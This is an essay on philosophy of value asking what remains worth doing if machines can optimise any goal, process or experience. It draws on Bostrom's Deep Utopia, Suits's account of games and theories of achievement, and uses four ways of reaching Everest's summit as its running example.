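# Whether experiences can be modelled and optimised as targets, and what remains of human value

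## What the question asks and the distinctions it needs

Philosophers and AI researchers have begun to ask what people would still have reason to value if machines could easily achieve any practical goal. A common answer is doing things and the experience of doing them, since a machine that delivers a result provides neither. Others reply that a machine can aim at an activity or an experience as readily as at a result, once someone has described it well enough to measure. The dispute is mostly philosophical and draws on older work about well-being and value, but parts of it depend on facts about brains and computer systems.

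### Four ways up Everest

Suppose a woman wants to stand on the summit of Everest and has four options. She can take a helicopter. She can climb in the ordinary way, over several weeks. She can climb while tiny machines, without her knowledge, firm up the snow under her boots and add a little force to each step, so that she comes down believing she did it all herself. Or she can stay at home while a device gives her the feeling of the whole climb and a lasting memory of it.

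Everest comes up often in discussions of Nick Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* (2024), a philosopher's book about life after technology has solved every practical problem. Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, a blogger's essay on the book, says that everyone regards taking a helicopter to the summit as cheating. It also says that people can already hire one to do this, which is an overstatement. Only one pilot has ever put a helicopter on the summit, a Frenchman who held a skid against the snow for 3 minutes and 50 seconds in May 2005, after removing the passenger seats to save weight. Climbers do sometimes fly part of the route. Anker (2014), a mountaineer with three Everest ascents, mentions the Chinese climber Wang Jing, who flew past one of its most dangerous sections.

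The four options differ in outcome, process and experience. The outcome is the state in which an episode ends. The process is how that state came about, including who did what. The experience is what the episode was like for the person who lived it.

| Option | Outcome | Process | Experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flight | She is on the summit | A pilot flew her there | A short, loud ride and a view |
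| Plain climb | She is on the summit | She climbed | Weeks of effort, then arrival |
| Helped climb | She is on the summit | She climbed, and machines did an unknown share | The same as the plain climb |
| Implant | She is at home | Nobody climbed | The same as the plain climb |

The flight shares only its outcome with the plain climb, and the implant shares only the experience. The helped climb has the same outcome and experience as the plain one and differs only in process, in a way she will never detect. Real shortcuts rarely change the process alone. In *xenon and zen*, the mountaineer Jake Norton complains that one assisted ascent reached the summit but diminished the experience. He thinks the climbers missed sunrises, hours in a tent with old friends, and tea with strangers on the walk in. The helped climb would keep most of these, so anyone who objects to hidden help needs a different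 reason.

### Value for its own sake

In 1923 the British climber George Mallory was asked what use there was in climbing Everest. He answered, as Anker quotes him, that "it is no use". He was denying that the climb had instrumental value, which is worth as a means to something else. If the climb is still worth anything, it must have final value, which is worth for its own sake.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) describes a simple way to find final value, which is to keep asking why something is good. For example, helping people is good because it meets their needs, and meeting their needs is good because it pleases them. At some point the answer has to be that the thing is just good, because otherwise nothing earlier in the chain would be good either.

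Philosophers long assumed that a thing's final value, the value it has for its own sake, could depend only on its internal properties. In *Two distinctions in goodness* (2012, first published in 1983), Korsgaard argued that this assumption conflates two distinctions. One is between final and instrumental value, and the other is between intrinsic value, which a thing has because of its internal properties, and extrinsic value, which it has because of its relations to other things. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen, in *A Distinction in Value* (1999), attribute to Korsgaard and two other philosophers the claim that some final values are not intrinsic. Shelly Kagan's example is the pen Lincoln used to sign the Emancipation Proclamation. The pen may be valuable for its own sake, but its value comes from its history, so another pen from the same box would not have it.

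This matters for Everest because two women can stand on the summit with the same view when only one of them climbed there. If final value can depend on history, the climber's being there may be worth more for its own sake than the other woman's. Some philosophers still hold that all final value rests on internal properties, but they can reach much the same conclusion by valuing the climb and arrival as a whole. On either account there is process value, meaning final value that lies in how someone does a thing.

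### The post-instrumental condition

Bostrom calls a world post-instrumental when no practical purpose requires human effort. Hammerton (2024), in a review of *Deep Utopia*, explains that this goes well beyond the end of paid work. If machines did all the jobs, people would still have to exercise to get fit and study to learn Greek. In Bostrom's scenario, nanobots condition the body during sleep, and brain edits provide the knowledge of Greek. Bostrom calls the loss of jobs "shallow redundancy" and the loss of nearly everything else "deep redundancy".

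Some people would still not get what they want under this condition. In Clearer Thinking's *The path to utopia* (2024), a podcast interview, Bostrom described two billionaires who each want the largest yacht in the world. One of them will be disappointed however rich the world becomes. But neither can improve his chances by working, because AI systems would do any job better and more cheaply. Machines may also be unable to do a few things better than people. An article on the book in The Independent mentions a child's drawing for its parents.

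This scenario is hypothetical. People still have to earn the rent and brush their teeth, and Bostrom likens such necessities to an insect's exoskeleton, which holds the soft parts in shape. He told the podcast that in the book he sets aside the problems of reaching the scenario safely, including how to make AI systems do what people intend and how to stop people misusing them. The Independent describes it as "years or millennia away", which is too wide a range to be much of a forecast. The scenario helps philosophers distinguish values from one another, and Bostrom compares it to a particle accelerator, in which extreme conditions reveal what things are made of. The conclusions they reach this way are conditional on the scenario, and do not show that anyone's effort is pointless today.

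### Optimisers, targets and proxies

An optimiser is a system that searches among possible actions for those that score highest on some measure. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), a paper on how trained AI systems might come to have objectives of their own, gives a similar definition. The search has to happen inside the system. A bottle cap is not an optimiser because it doesn't search for anything, even though it keeps water in a bottle very well. The person who considered various designs and chose that one was an optimiser. A program that compares routes up Everest is one too.

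In *Measuring Optimization Power*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a way to measure how powerful an optimiser is. He ranks every possible outcome by preference, then counts those at least as good as the one that occurred. If there are ten out of a thousand, the optimiser has reached the top one per cent of possibilities, and a smaller percentage means a more powerful optimiser. The calculation needs a ranking and some way to measure the space of possibilities, but it works the same way whatever the ranked items are.

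The target is whatever the measure rewards. If a planner's measure is the chance that the woman is on the summit by Friday, her presence there is the target, and the planner will pick the helicopter. Usually the planner cannot observe the target directly and has to rely on a proxy, a measurable stand-in such as the reading from a GPS tracker in her jacket. A proxy can be satisfied when the target is not, for example if a guide carries the jacket to the summit without her.

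Research on human welfare relies heavily on proxies, such as questionnaire answers, which are distinct from the feelings they report. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* notes that psychologists measure happiness through self-reports and daily questionnaires. Economists found pleasure hard to compare between people, so they turned to the preferences people reveal in their choices, sometimes measured in money.

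### What would make a climb good for her

Which of the four options is best for the woman depends on what makes a life go well for the person living it. Most philosophers sort the answers into three families, following Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). *Philosophical Taxonomies of Well Being* argues against that division and for a broader classification. The families do overlap. If a pleasure is just an experience that someone wants to continue, for example, hedonism starts to look like a theory about desire. The old division is still good enough for the four options because it produces clear disagreements about them.

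Hedonists hold that a life goes well to the extent that pleasure outweighs pain. In Jeremy Bentham's version, only the duration and intensity of the feelings count. A hedonist must rate the helped climb, the implant and the plain climb equally if they feel the same. The flight might even rank highest, because so much of a real ascent is cold, sickness and fear.

Desire theorists hold that a life goes well to the extent that the person's desires are fulfilled, so their verdict depends on exactly what she wants. If she wants to stand on the summit, only the implant leaves her desire unfulfilled. If she wants to get there by her own strength, only the unaided climb fulfils her desire, even if she never finds out about the hidden help. If she wants only the experience of climbing, she could take the implant and lose nothing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy similarly distinguishes wanting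 to write a great novel from wanting the experience of writing one.

Objective-list theorists hold that certain things, such as knowledge and friendship, are good for people whether or not they enjoy or want them. Their verdict depends on how the list is worded. The psychologist Martin Seligman includes accomplishment. By that standard the plain climb does best, the helped climb counts to some unclear degree, and the implant doesn't count. William Frankena's list of things good in themselves instead includes "experiences of achievement", which the implant supplies. An accomplishment may also have to be worthwhile to count. Peter Singer, the Princeton bioethicist, doubts that climbing Everest still qualifies, since the ascent takes no great mountaineering skill and many who attempt it seem to be after status.

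The three families differ most sharply over the implant. It closely resembles the experience machine, Robert Nozick's thought experiment against the view that only experience matters.

### The argument, and what would escape it

In a post-instrumental world, anyone can reach a summit quickly without climbing. The view is just as good, but a climber's effort is no longer needed to get there. People who think climbing would still be worth doing therefore have to find its value in the process or the experience. Games already work this way. A golfer could carry the ball to each hole by hand, but as Bostrom points out, the aim of golf includes a restriction on the means.

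The next step is to make the process or the experience the optimiser's target. A process is a trajectory, a whole history of states and actions, and a programmer can write a measure that rewards some histories over others. An experience may be harder to measure, but if reports or brain activity track it closely enough, a system can score it too. If the measure rewards a climb that looks and feels unaided and ends safely, we should expect the optimiser to produce something like the helped climb. If this is right, being a process or an experience isn't enough to protect something from being optimised.

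The argument can be challenged at several points. A description of a process may leave out whatever made it valuable, and a measure of experience may track something else. Nor is a value necessarily lost because an optimiser can aim at it. An optimiser that aimed at the woman's plain climb might arrange the permit and then leave her alone. The worrying conclusion requires a further premise, that aiming at such values tends to replace or spoil them, and this is the premise that most needs evidence. Modelling may do some damage even before anyone optimises. Astral Codex Ten imagines a computer that predicts, from a weightlifter's genes and training plan, exactly how much he will lift in a year's time, and asks whether weightlifting would still be a sport.

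Call a value that escapes the argument a safe remainder. This is a working definition and not a term from the literature. It consists of three tests:

1. Does the value keep its worth when goals are cheap?
2. Is it impossible to have the value without the person?
3. Does the value survive when an optimiser aims at it?

The tests concern only how secure a value would be in a world full of capable optimisers, so something that fails them may still be well worth having.

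Small pleasures don't lose their value when they become easy to produce. Bostrom suggests that a 162,330th cup of tea, on someone's 200th birthday, may be worth as much as one a century earlier. But ease of production does threaten things that people value for their own sake only if they are also useful. Korsgaard thinks luxurious instruments are like this, and a parent's pride in earning the family's living may be too. The pride is more than a means to an end, but it could hardly last once the family no longer needed the money.

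The useful way to read the question about the person is strictly, as whether anything else could do her part for her. If the question were only whether somebody is needed, every pleasure would qualify, because every pleasure needs somebody to feel it. Spencer Greenberg, who interviewed Bostrom for Clearer Thinking, gave the example of a wedding speech. A friend who has an AI system write it may deliver a very good speech and still fail to do what the couple asked of him.

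Philosophers have long known of one case in which trying to optimise an experience undermines it, called the paradox of hedonism. A person who sets out to maximise her own pleasure cannot lose herself in a book or a game, and so misses the pleasure it would give her. In this case, the same person is both pursuing the pleasure and trying to enjoy it. A separate system could pursue it for her without her ever thinking about it, and the paradox does not settle whether that would still undermine her enjoyment.

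## Why an activity can be worth more than its result

### Activities with and without an end

Aristotle distinguished activities that aim at a goal outside themselves from activities that contain their own goal. Driving to Toronto is the first kind, a *kinesis*, or movement, because it aims at being in Toronto. Contemplation is the second kind, an *energeia*, usually translated as "activity" or "actuality", because it does not aim to produce anything. Being absorbed in a book is similar, since the reader is not waiting for the last page. *Games and the Good* (2006), a pair of papers by Hurka and Tasioulas on the value of games, gives a grammatical test for telling the two kinds apart. Someone who has driven to Toronto is no longer driving there, whereas someone who has contemplated may still be contemplating.

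Aristotle ranked contemplation above any movement because he thought a movement gets its value from its goal. He wrote that where an action has a product, the product is by nature better than the action. On this view, climbing Everest can be worth no more than standing on top of it. Anyone who believes in process value therefore has to either look for it in activities with no outside goal or deny that a goal-directed activity gets all its worth from the goal.

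Kieran Setiya (2014), in *The Midlife Crisis*, looks to activities with no outside goal. He calls an activity telic if it has a built-in point at which it is finished, and atelic if it has none. Walking home, buying a house and writing an essay are telic. Going for a walk is atelic because a walker can stop but has nothing to complete, and the same is true of studying philosophy or spending time with friends. Setiya thinks this distinction may be what Aristotle meant in a notoriously difficult passage of the *Metaphysics*, though he admits it is hard to be sure.

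Setiya's main case is John Stuart Mill, who at twenty, already in low spirits, asked himself whether he would be happy if every reform he wanted came about at once, and answered no. Mill first explained this by the paradox of hedonism. Setiya finds this diagnosis bizarre, since Mill had been aiming to improve the world, not to make himself happy. Setiya thinks the trouble was that Mill's aim was a task to complete and set aside. Schopenhauer thought that people swing between the pain of wanting things and the boredom of having them. Setiya believes Schopenhauer exaggerated the pain but saw something true about projects, since a person who cares only about projects spends her days trying to finish the things that give her life purpose. He compares this to making friends for the sake of saying goodbye.

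Setiya's remedy is to care more about atelic activities, which may only require reversing one's reasons. Someone who studies Aristotle to write an essay could instead write the essay to study Aristotle. He told MIT News, in *How philosophy can solve your midlife crisis*, that it matters for some of the important things in a life to be atelic, and he gave parenting as an example. He doesn't claim that telic ends are worthless.

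Mill's question describes the post-instrumental condition quite closely, and atelic activities seem well suited to it. A machine cannot complete an evening with friends for someone, because the evening has no goal to complete. But Setiya points out that nobody can do philosophy without doing something telic, such as reading a book or working through a problem. If machines had already solved every problem, a philosopher would have less to work on.

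The reversal of reasons can also look wrong. A doctor who treats patients in order to be at work has missed the point of medicine, which is that the patients get better. Her work is worth doing because that end matters. Setiya partly answers this objection. Composing music would be pointless if nobody had reason to play it or hear it, so the value of composing derives from the value of playing and hearing music. That doesn't mean composing adds nothing to the life of someone who could listen all day instead, and a derived value can still be the greater of the two. This answer works better for music than for medicine, because music will still be worth hearing when machines can write it, whereas a population without disease has no use for doctors.

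### What makes something a game

Most of what people do has a goal, including climbing a mountain. The Canadian philosopher Bernard Suits used a definition of games to show how such an activity could matter more than its goal. He gave the definition in *The Elements of Sport* (1973) and built a book around it, *The Grasshopper* (1978).

According to Suits, every game has a goal that someone could describe without mentioning the game. In golf, the goal is to get a ball into a hole in the ground. He calls this the pre-lusory goal, from *ludus*, the Latin for game. Achieving it is not the same as winning. A runner could cross the line first by cutting across the infield, and a boxer could put his opponent down for a count of ten by shooting him, but neither would have won.

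A game also has rules that forbid the most efficient ways of reaching the goal. A golfer may not carry the ball down the fairway and drop it in. Suits calls these constitutive rules, and someone who breaks one isn't playing the game at all. Breaking a rule of skill, such as keeping one's eye on the ball, only means playing badly. The inventor of a game has to forbid some ways of reaching the goal, or there is no game, but must leave at least one way to reach it. Suits imagines an impossible race in which runners may not leave the track and the finish line is somewhere off it.

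Finally, players accept the rules just because the rules make the activity possible. Suits calls this the lusory attitude. A farmer who harvests by hand because he can't afford a machine also uses inefficient means, as Hurka notes, but he would much rather have the machine, so he is not playing a game. Suits illustrates the attitude with a conversation. Smith wants to get from A to C to hear a concert, and can't see why anyone would support a rule against going through B. Jones, who turns out to be in a race, explains that he wants to get from A to C without going through B, and has no particular interest in being at C.

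Suits's short definition of playing a game is "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". It covers an ordinary climb of Everest if the climber knows about helicopters and still wants to climb. In *ChatGPT and the Meaning of Life*, Harvey Lederman prefers the term "artificial projects" to "games" because the definition also includes the race to the South Pole.

Suits thought that games would fill a utopia. His argument starts from prudence, by which he meant a readiness to give up something good, such as leisure, only when something better, such as survival, requires it, and as rarely as possible. In a passage quoted in The Marginalian's *The Grasshopper, the Game of Life, and the “Lusory Attitude”* (2026), he concludes that the ideal of prudence is "its own extinction". If work succeeded completely, there would be no work left to do. In his utopia, people can order a house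 by telepathy, but one inhabitant decides to build houses by carpentry because it takes more skill. By Suits's definition, he is playing a game, as is anyone who chooses to do by hand what they could do by pressing a button.

The conclusion is partly a matter of definition. Once every instrumental good is available without effort, anyone who sets out to make or reach something must be using unnecessary means. The argument does not show that an evening with friends is a game, or that games are the best thing in life. Hurka admires Suits's definition but finds his case for the latter claim unpersuasive. It is also unclear whether a goal as trivial as getting a ball into a hole could sustain anyone for long. Antunes, in *Utopia, “Game-Playing,” and Formalism*, argues that Suits's utopia and his account of games both rest on formalism. A utopian could use a definition based on goals and rules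 to determine whether she is playing a game, but not to decide which games are worth playing for a century.

The philosopher Christopher Yorke raises a related dilemma. Utopian games won't make an endless life bearable if they are much like ours, but if they are very different, nobody knows what they are, which makes them a strange thing to hope for. Suits seems to have felt this worry himself. Near the end of *The Grasshopper*, his hero has a vision of utopians who decide that a life of mere games is hardly worth living and start persuading themselves that their carpentry is necessary.

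### Difficulty and achievement

Hurka thinks that when unnecessary struggle is good, its difficulty makes it so, because succeeding at hard things is good in itself. Rules that forbid the easy way to a goal usually make the goal hard to reach, but not always. In rock, paper, scissors, a player may not wait to see what her opponent throws, yet the game is still easy, and Hurka thinks there is little value in playing it.

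One of Hurka's arguments comes from the idea of achievement. Tying a shoelace is not normally an achievement, and building a successful business is a greater one than making a single sale. He says these differences depend largely on how hard the things are. His other argument starts from Nozick's experience machine. People on the machine may think they are climbing Everest, but they are wrong about where they are and never realise any goal. Hurka concludes that a good life includes a rational connection to reality, made up of knowledge and achievement. A person who knows something has beliefs that match the world, and not by luck. A person who achieves something makes the world match her goal, and had good reason to believe that she would.

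He adds a simple model, which he calls artificial, to show why complicated achievements are worth more. Suppose an ascent has seven goals. The main goal is to reach the summit, two goals serve it directly, and two more serve each of those. Every goal the climber achieves earns one unit of value, plus one more for each goal she achieved as a means to it. The four lowest goals earn one unit each, the two in the middle earn three each, and the summit earns seven, for a total of 17. Seven unconnected achievements would earn only seven. Arriving at the summit without complex means, as a helicopter passenger does, might earn one. A climber who achieved the other six goals but turned back just below the summit would still earn ten.

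Hurka also thinks that if difficulty is good, loving it for its own sake is a further good. A golfer who accepts the rules because they make golf hard has this further good, but a professional who plays the same shots and cares only about the prize money does not.

Difficulty seems worthless in some tasks, however. Counting the sand on a beach grain by grain would be extremely hard, and it would be a terrible way to spend a life. The model can accommodate this example because Hurka is willing to deny significant value to achievements that repeat the same step. He has more trouble with brute strength, and leaves open why people admire the physical side of weightlifting but not of pie-eating contests. A pointless task can also have plenty of variety, such as building a machine with four hundred different moving parts to butter one slice of toast. This task would score highly on the model. That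 may count against the model, although people do admire such machines.

John Tasioulas, who wrote the other half of *Games and the Good*, thinks the main good in games is play, not achievement. According to *Games and the Good Life*, he holds that winning is worth something only because there is already something good about playing, usually the play itself. That fits charades better than chess. A family can enjoy an evening of charades without anyone playing well, but a grandmaster who has spent thirty years on chess presumably wants more from it than play. Whether play explains the value of achievement, or the reverse, may differ from game to game.

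Hurka accepts part of the objection that activities borrow their worth from their results. If two activities are equally hard and only one produces something good, he thinks that one is better in itself as well as more useful. He therefore thinks we should admire Nelson Mandela more than Tiger Woods or Garry Kasparov. Utopia would lack this extra good. Its inhabitants could go through all the procedures of farming or medicine, but they would not be feeding or curing anyone who would otherwise have gone without. Like a parent's pride in earning the family's living, this good disappears when goals become easy to achieve. Hurka doesn't conclude that utopia would be worse overall. A perfect world would also lack compassion for real pain, which G. E. Moore counted as a good, but nobody wants to bring back pain for the sake of compassion. Activities in utopia would still have value as processes.

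Gwen Bradford, a former student of Hurka's, gives a different account of difficulty in her book *Achievement* (2015). She says an achievement consists of a process and a product. The process must be difficult and must competently cause the product, which means roughly that the person understands well enough how her actions bring it about. Someone who wanders onto a summit in thick fog has not achieved the ascent, however tired she is. For Bradford, difficulty depends on how intense the effort is and how long it lasts. Running a marathon is therefore clearly difficult, although it has few parts and most of them are alike.

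The helped climb on Everest is an awkward case for Bradford's account, because the woman has put in weeks of effort but has some false beliefs about how she got up the mountain. The definition leaves open how much hidden help would spoil the achievement. Measuring difficulty by effort also implies, oddly, that a gifted climber who finds the route easy has achieved less than one who struggles, and that a drug that made everybody clumsy would put more achievements within reach. Nor does effort explain why anyone should take up a pointless task. Bradford answers that effort exercises the will, which she regards as a characteristic human capacity. On this view even a pointless struggle has some value, which many people will doubt.

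### Wanting to win for the sake of trying

In *Games and the art of agency*, C. Thi Nguyen thinks that Suits's definition leaves out some games, such as role-playing games without obstacles, but that it reveals something strange about motivation. People normally adopt a means for the sake of an end, but in what he calls striving play, they adopt an end for the sake of the means. A striving player makes herself want to win so that she can have the struggle, while an achievement player wants the win itself or the money that comes with it. One person can be both at once, for example when playing poker.

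Nguyen's evidence that striving play exists comes partly from playing racquetball with his wife. They are evenly matched, and he imagines a professional offering free lessons to him alone. Someone who only wanted to win would accept. But refusing seems reasonable, because the lessons would make the games lopsided and no longer fun. During a game, though, he still has to try wholeheartedly to beat her. He also describes "stupid games", such as Twister, in which the best part is failing. The players have to try to stay upright, or the collapse isn't funny. But if they cared only about staying upright, they would have no reason to enjoy the collapse.

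A striving player might want fitness, or difficulty for its own sake. Nguyen is most interested in the aesthetic experience of one's own activity. He compares dancing alone with rock climbing. Both can feel graceful, but a climber's movement is also elegant as a solution to the problem of how to climb the rock. When her abilities are barely enough to solve it, she experiences a harmony between herself and the challenge that no spectator can share.

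Hurka notes in his review of Nguyen's later book on games that it strongly emphasises the aesthetic side, whereas he would stress achievement. Nguyen replies in *Defending Games* that games are distinctive for where their value lies, not for which value it is. The value must bear some special relation to the struggle against obstacles, but it could be achievement, beauty, education or exercise. The two are closer on this point than they sound, since the difficulty in Hurka's account also lies in the struggle.

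Striving play seems to depend on what the player cares about outside the game. Nguyen can turn down the lessons because he cares about his health and about enjoying the time with his wife, and he can forget about winning once the match is over. Someone whose goals were all disposable would have no basis for choosing them.

In "On the Usefulness of Final Ends" (1992), Harry Frankfurt argued that final ends, the things a person wants for their own sake, are useful because they give her something to do. Training is worthwhile to a climber because it gets her to the summit, but wanting to reach the summit is also useful to her because it gives her a reason to train. If she wanted nothing for its own sake, she would have no reason to do anything as a means, and so nothing useful to do. Someone deciding what to devote herself to can therefore sensibly ask how much there would be to do as well as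 how good the result would be. A modest goal that takes years of absorbing work may suit her better than a grand one she could reach quickly.

This can sound like a recommendation to waste time. Setiya remarks that if extra means made an end better, people would have reason to pursue their ends in the most elaborate and indirect ways, though he cites Frankfurt for a qualification. A deeper difficulty is that nobody can care about something merely because she needs something to care about. If the woman wants only an occupation, collecting stamps would suit her as well as climbing Everest, and she has no reason to keep climbing when it gets unpleasant. Frankfurt held that what people care about is largely not up to them. If so, the usefulness of having a final end may give her a reason to look for one, but it can't make her care about what she finds.

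Goals that are easy to achieve are a particular problem for this account. A final end gives someone work only if she has to work to reach it. If she wants her village to have clean water and a machine provides it the same afternoon, her goal is met and she has nothing left to do. In a world where machines can do this, the ends that still keep people busy are like Jones's end in the race, which includes a restriction on how he gets to C. Bostrom's proposals for a post-instrumental life rely on games for much the same reason.

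### What each account requires of the climber

Some of these accounts require the woman on Everest to reach the summit, one requires the climb to feel a certain way, and several require neither.

| Where the value lies | Must she reach the summit? | Must it feel a certain way? |
|---|---|---|
| Atelic activity (Aristotle, Setiya) | No, since being in the mountains has no finishing point | No |
| Playing a game (Suits) | No, since a loser has still played | No |
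| Difficulty (Hurka) | Yes, for the full value | No, though pleasure in the difficulty is a further good |
| Achievement (Bradford) | Yes, and through her own competence | No, though it must take effort |
| Aesthetic striving (Nguyen) | No | Yes |
| Useful final ends (Frankfurt) | No, but she must care about reaching it | No |

Where the answer is no in both columns, the activity still has to take place. An evening with friends needs no result or particular mood, but the friends have to be there. Someone who dreams that she is playing golf has not played golf. The implant therefore fails to satisfy almost every account in the table. It might satisfy aesthetic striving, since Nguyen values the experience of originating a solution, but even that is uncertain, because it would only seem to a person with the implant that she had originated one.

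The assisted climb is harder to judge. The woman was in the mountains, tried her best, enjoyed the movement and stood on the summit. She may have lost nothing by using the machines under her boots if the value lies in being there or in trying, but a good deal if it lies in what she achieved.

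## What Bostrom, Danaher and Lederman think would remain

Hurka, Bradford and Nguyen write about people who have jobs and bills. Three others ask what would be left if the jobs and bills disappeared: Bostrom in *Deep Utopia*, the Irish philosopher and lawyer John Danaher in *Automation and Utopia* (2019), and Harvey Lederman, a philosopher at the University of Texas at Austin, in his 2025 essay. All three are fairly hopeful and rely on something like Suits's games, but they disagree about how much people would lose.

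### Bostrom's five defences

In *AI and the meaning of life*, Cuthbertson reports that Bostrom sets up "five rings of defence" against futility. Each ring makes up for something the earlier ones leave out.

Bostrom starts with pleasure, in response to the fear that people with nothing to do would be miserable. Technology could supply as much of it as anyone wanted, through drugs or by acting directly on the brain. He told Clearer Thinking that this is a trite answer but that pleasure may still be "the most important single thing". He suspects that people who look down on it would change their minds if they tried it.

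Someone could feel wonderful and still have an empty mind, like Bostrom's example of a drug user lying on a flea-infested mattress in a dark room. His second defence, which he calls experience texture, gives the pleasure an object, such as a beautiful thing, a truth or someone's goodness. He notes that in some traditional pictures of heaven, the blessed feel love and happiness from contemplating God. Over a very long life, a person might run short of new things to understand. In Bi's *Transcript for Interview with Nick Bostrom* (2025), Bostrom suggests leaving some mysteries unsolved for later, like bottles of a rare champagne.

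The third defence, activity for its own sake, answers the complaint that the person described so far only receives things. She could dance, cook or walk in the mountains, and a machine that did these things in her place would not give her what she wanted.

But many activities need a goal, and in this world every goal has a shortcut. Bostrom's fourth defence is artificial purpose, a goal that someone adopts to have something to pursue. The goal has to include limits on how it can be reached, as the aim of golf does. Artificial purpose restores effort over time towards an end, though the end may be arbitrary.

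That arbitrariness can make the purpose seem fake, since nobody needs the ball to be in the hole. The fifth defence is entanglement with other people and their culture, which could supply purposes that a person hasn't made up. Suppose Ben wants Ann to do a certain thing herself, and Ann wants Ben to have what he wants. Ann then has a real reason to do it, and a machine can't do it for her. Bostrom admits that this version is "a bit hokey", but he thinks subtler ones are common. For example, a family couldn't keep up its traditions by sending robots to perform its rituals.

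Bostrom also expects people to notice what he calls quiet values, such as honouring their ancestors or giving their lives a pleasing shape. He compares them to stars, which are there all day but become visible only after sunset. A sceptic could accept that people would care more about such things but deny that they had always mattered so much. A retired man, for example, may become furious about his neighbour's hedge because he has little else to worry about, even if the hedge was never important.

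### When human nature can be rewritten

The five defences assume that people stay much as they are. Bostrom also imagines a "plastic" utopia, where people can change themselves as easily as their surroundings. On the book's web page, he describes human nature there as "fully malleable". Arena Magazine's *The Prophet of Doom Gets Positive*, a review of the book, explains that people could alter their bodies, emotions, mental abilities and desires with a thought or a pill. Bostrom told Bi that to install a skill, a machine would have to read a vast number of synapses, work out what they encode, plan changes that left the rest of the mind intact, and then make them.

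Pleasure and interest would both be easier to supply in a plastic world. According to Astral Codex Ten, Bostrom suggests that people who had run out of art could adjust their standards of interestingness and learn to enjoy ever finer distinctions. But anyone who can do that can also make herself find wallpaper fascinating. She could then no longer rely on boredom as a sign that something was missing, or take her fascination as much evidence that she had found something good.

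Malleability weakens artificial purpose more. A rule against helicopters keeps Everest hard for an ordinary body, but a climber who could rebuild her body might climb it easily. The rules would therefore have to restrict changes to the climber as well as to her equipment. She could also change her desires and stop wanting to reach the summit as soon as the climb became uncomfortable. Malleability helps in one respect. On Frankfurt's view, nobody can simply decide to care about a goal, but in a plastic world she could have herself altered to care about it. But if she could remove that care just as easily, it would give her little reason to persist when the climb got hard.

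Entanglement depends on other people's wishes staying the same. If Ben can edit his preferences, he can stop wanting Ann to do the thing herself, and she loses her purpose, though he might refuse to change. The wishes of a grandmother who has died are more dependable, because nobody can persuade her to want something else.

Activity for its own sake is a stronger candidate, although Arena Magazine reports that Bostrom finds many activities supposedly done for their own sake to be partly useful. His most uncomfortable example is parenting. He suggests that if a machine could raise a child better, parents who insisted on doing it themselves would slightly harm the child. Lederman isn't sure that they should stop, because he thinks the value of helping one another with small things might outweigh the drawback of doing them worse than a robot.

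In *Bostrom's Deep Utopia*, the economist Robin Hanson doubts that the inhabitants of such a future would share Bostrom's values. He points out that Bostrom's book has little to offer people who care about honour, conquest or having countless descendants, as many people in the past did. If he is right, the five defences may suit present-day academics better than the people who would live in that future.

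### Alexander's ladder

In his Astral Codex Ten review, Scott Alexander reads Bostrom's book as an argument about cheating. The simplest way to make everyone happy is wireheading, which means producing pleasure or satisfaction directly in the mind, without its usual causes. The same methods could produce a feeling of profound meaning, so nobody would have to feel that life was pointless, but some people would still object that the feelings were false or contemptible. Alexander arranges Bostrom's proposals as answers to people with increasingly strict standards.

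| What the person insists on | What Bostrom can offer |
|---|---|
| No wireheading | Great art and science, with a better mind to appreciate them |
| Nothing that resembles wireheading | A country gentleman's day of tea, walks with the dog and Jane Austen |
| Drama and a chance of failure | Sport and games, including Everest |
| Making a difference to someone | A friend who pledges to be sad unless she climbs Everest, or a contest that her community cares about |
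| A difference that nobody arranged for her benefit | Religious ritual, or a dead grandmother's wish that her descendants remember her |
| A unique contribution to the lives of many living people | Perhaps nothing |

Alexander finds the friend's pledge gimmicky. He is less troubled that the strictest standard may be impossible to meet, because most people don't meet it now. They are just getting by, not transforming society.

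His main objection concerns sport and relies on the computer that predicts exactly how much a weightlifter will lift. He argues that weightlifting is exciting now because nobody fully understands genes or training, so an unknown lifter may turn out to have a rare gift, or someone may discover a better programme. With such a computer, a few people with ideal genes would compete over who could follow the best training plan most exactly, and a lifter who missed a session for his mother's funeral would lose the gold medal to one who missed none. A team game would be harder to predict, but partly because of chance events such as gusts of wind. If people could also choose their genes or buy robot bodies, even defining an unfair advantage would be hard.

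This objection is stronger against sport as a spectacle than against sport as something to do. A woman who knows to the minute how long her marathon will take still has to run it, and by Bradford's standard the run takes as much effort as before. Hurka even holds that people achieve something only if they had good reason to expect success. Alexander's computer takes the training plan as an input, so it doesn't predict whether the lifter will stick to the plan, which depends on his will. Knowing the result would do more harm to Nguyen's racquetball matches, because two players who both knew the final score would find it hard to try wholeheartedly to win.

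Alexander has a similar worry about religion. If people became vastly more intelligent, they might work out which religion was true. If none was, worship would lose its point, and if one was, going to church might feel like a chore. The only proposal he likes without reservation is one Bostrom mentions briefly, for zones where no machine would rescue people.

### Danaher on work and games

Lederman quotes Danaher's claim that "work is bad for most people most of the time", from which Danaher concludes that people should try to make themselves obsolete at work sooner. Danaher also thinks automation threatens human flourishing in five ways, which the economist Marinescu summarises in *Comments on Betsey Stevenson's article*.

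Two of these threats come directly from the loss of work. Danaher calls one the severance problem. When machines do the work, they cut the connection between what people do and what happens in the world, which reduces people's sense of achievement. A woman may be glad that her village has clean water, but if a machine supplied it, she can't count it as her own achievement. The other is the agency problem, in which people lose opportunities to exercise their virtues and to contribute something of value to others. Danaher also worries that machines will capture people's attention, make the world harder to understand, and manipulate their choices.

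Danaher's answer is a life of games and virtual worlds. He prefers leaving most of the practical work to machines over merging people with technology so that they can keep up. Sports and board games can count as virtual worlds, as well as computer simulations, because their stakes are trivial compared with those of farming or medicine. The players' emotions, friendships and skills can still be real. He follows Suits in thinking that people could find plenty to master in such a life.

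Games do repair severance on a small scale, since a chess player's moves decide the game as long as the rules keep computers out. They do less for agency, because nobody needs her to win. Marinescu suggests that the right attitude might help, citing Hirayama, the hero of Wim Wenders's film *Perfect Days*, who cleans public toilets with great care. Marinescu argues that Hirayama's life is meaningful because he appreciates everyday things and has a sense of service, and that the particular job is unimportant. But his work serves the people who use the toilets. If a machine had already cleaned them, he could keep his attitude, but his work would no longer serve anyone.

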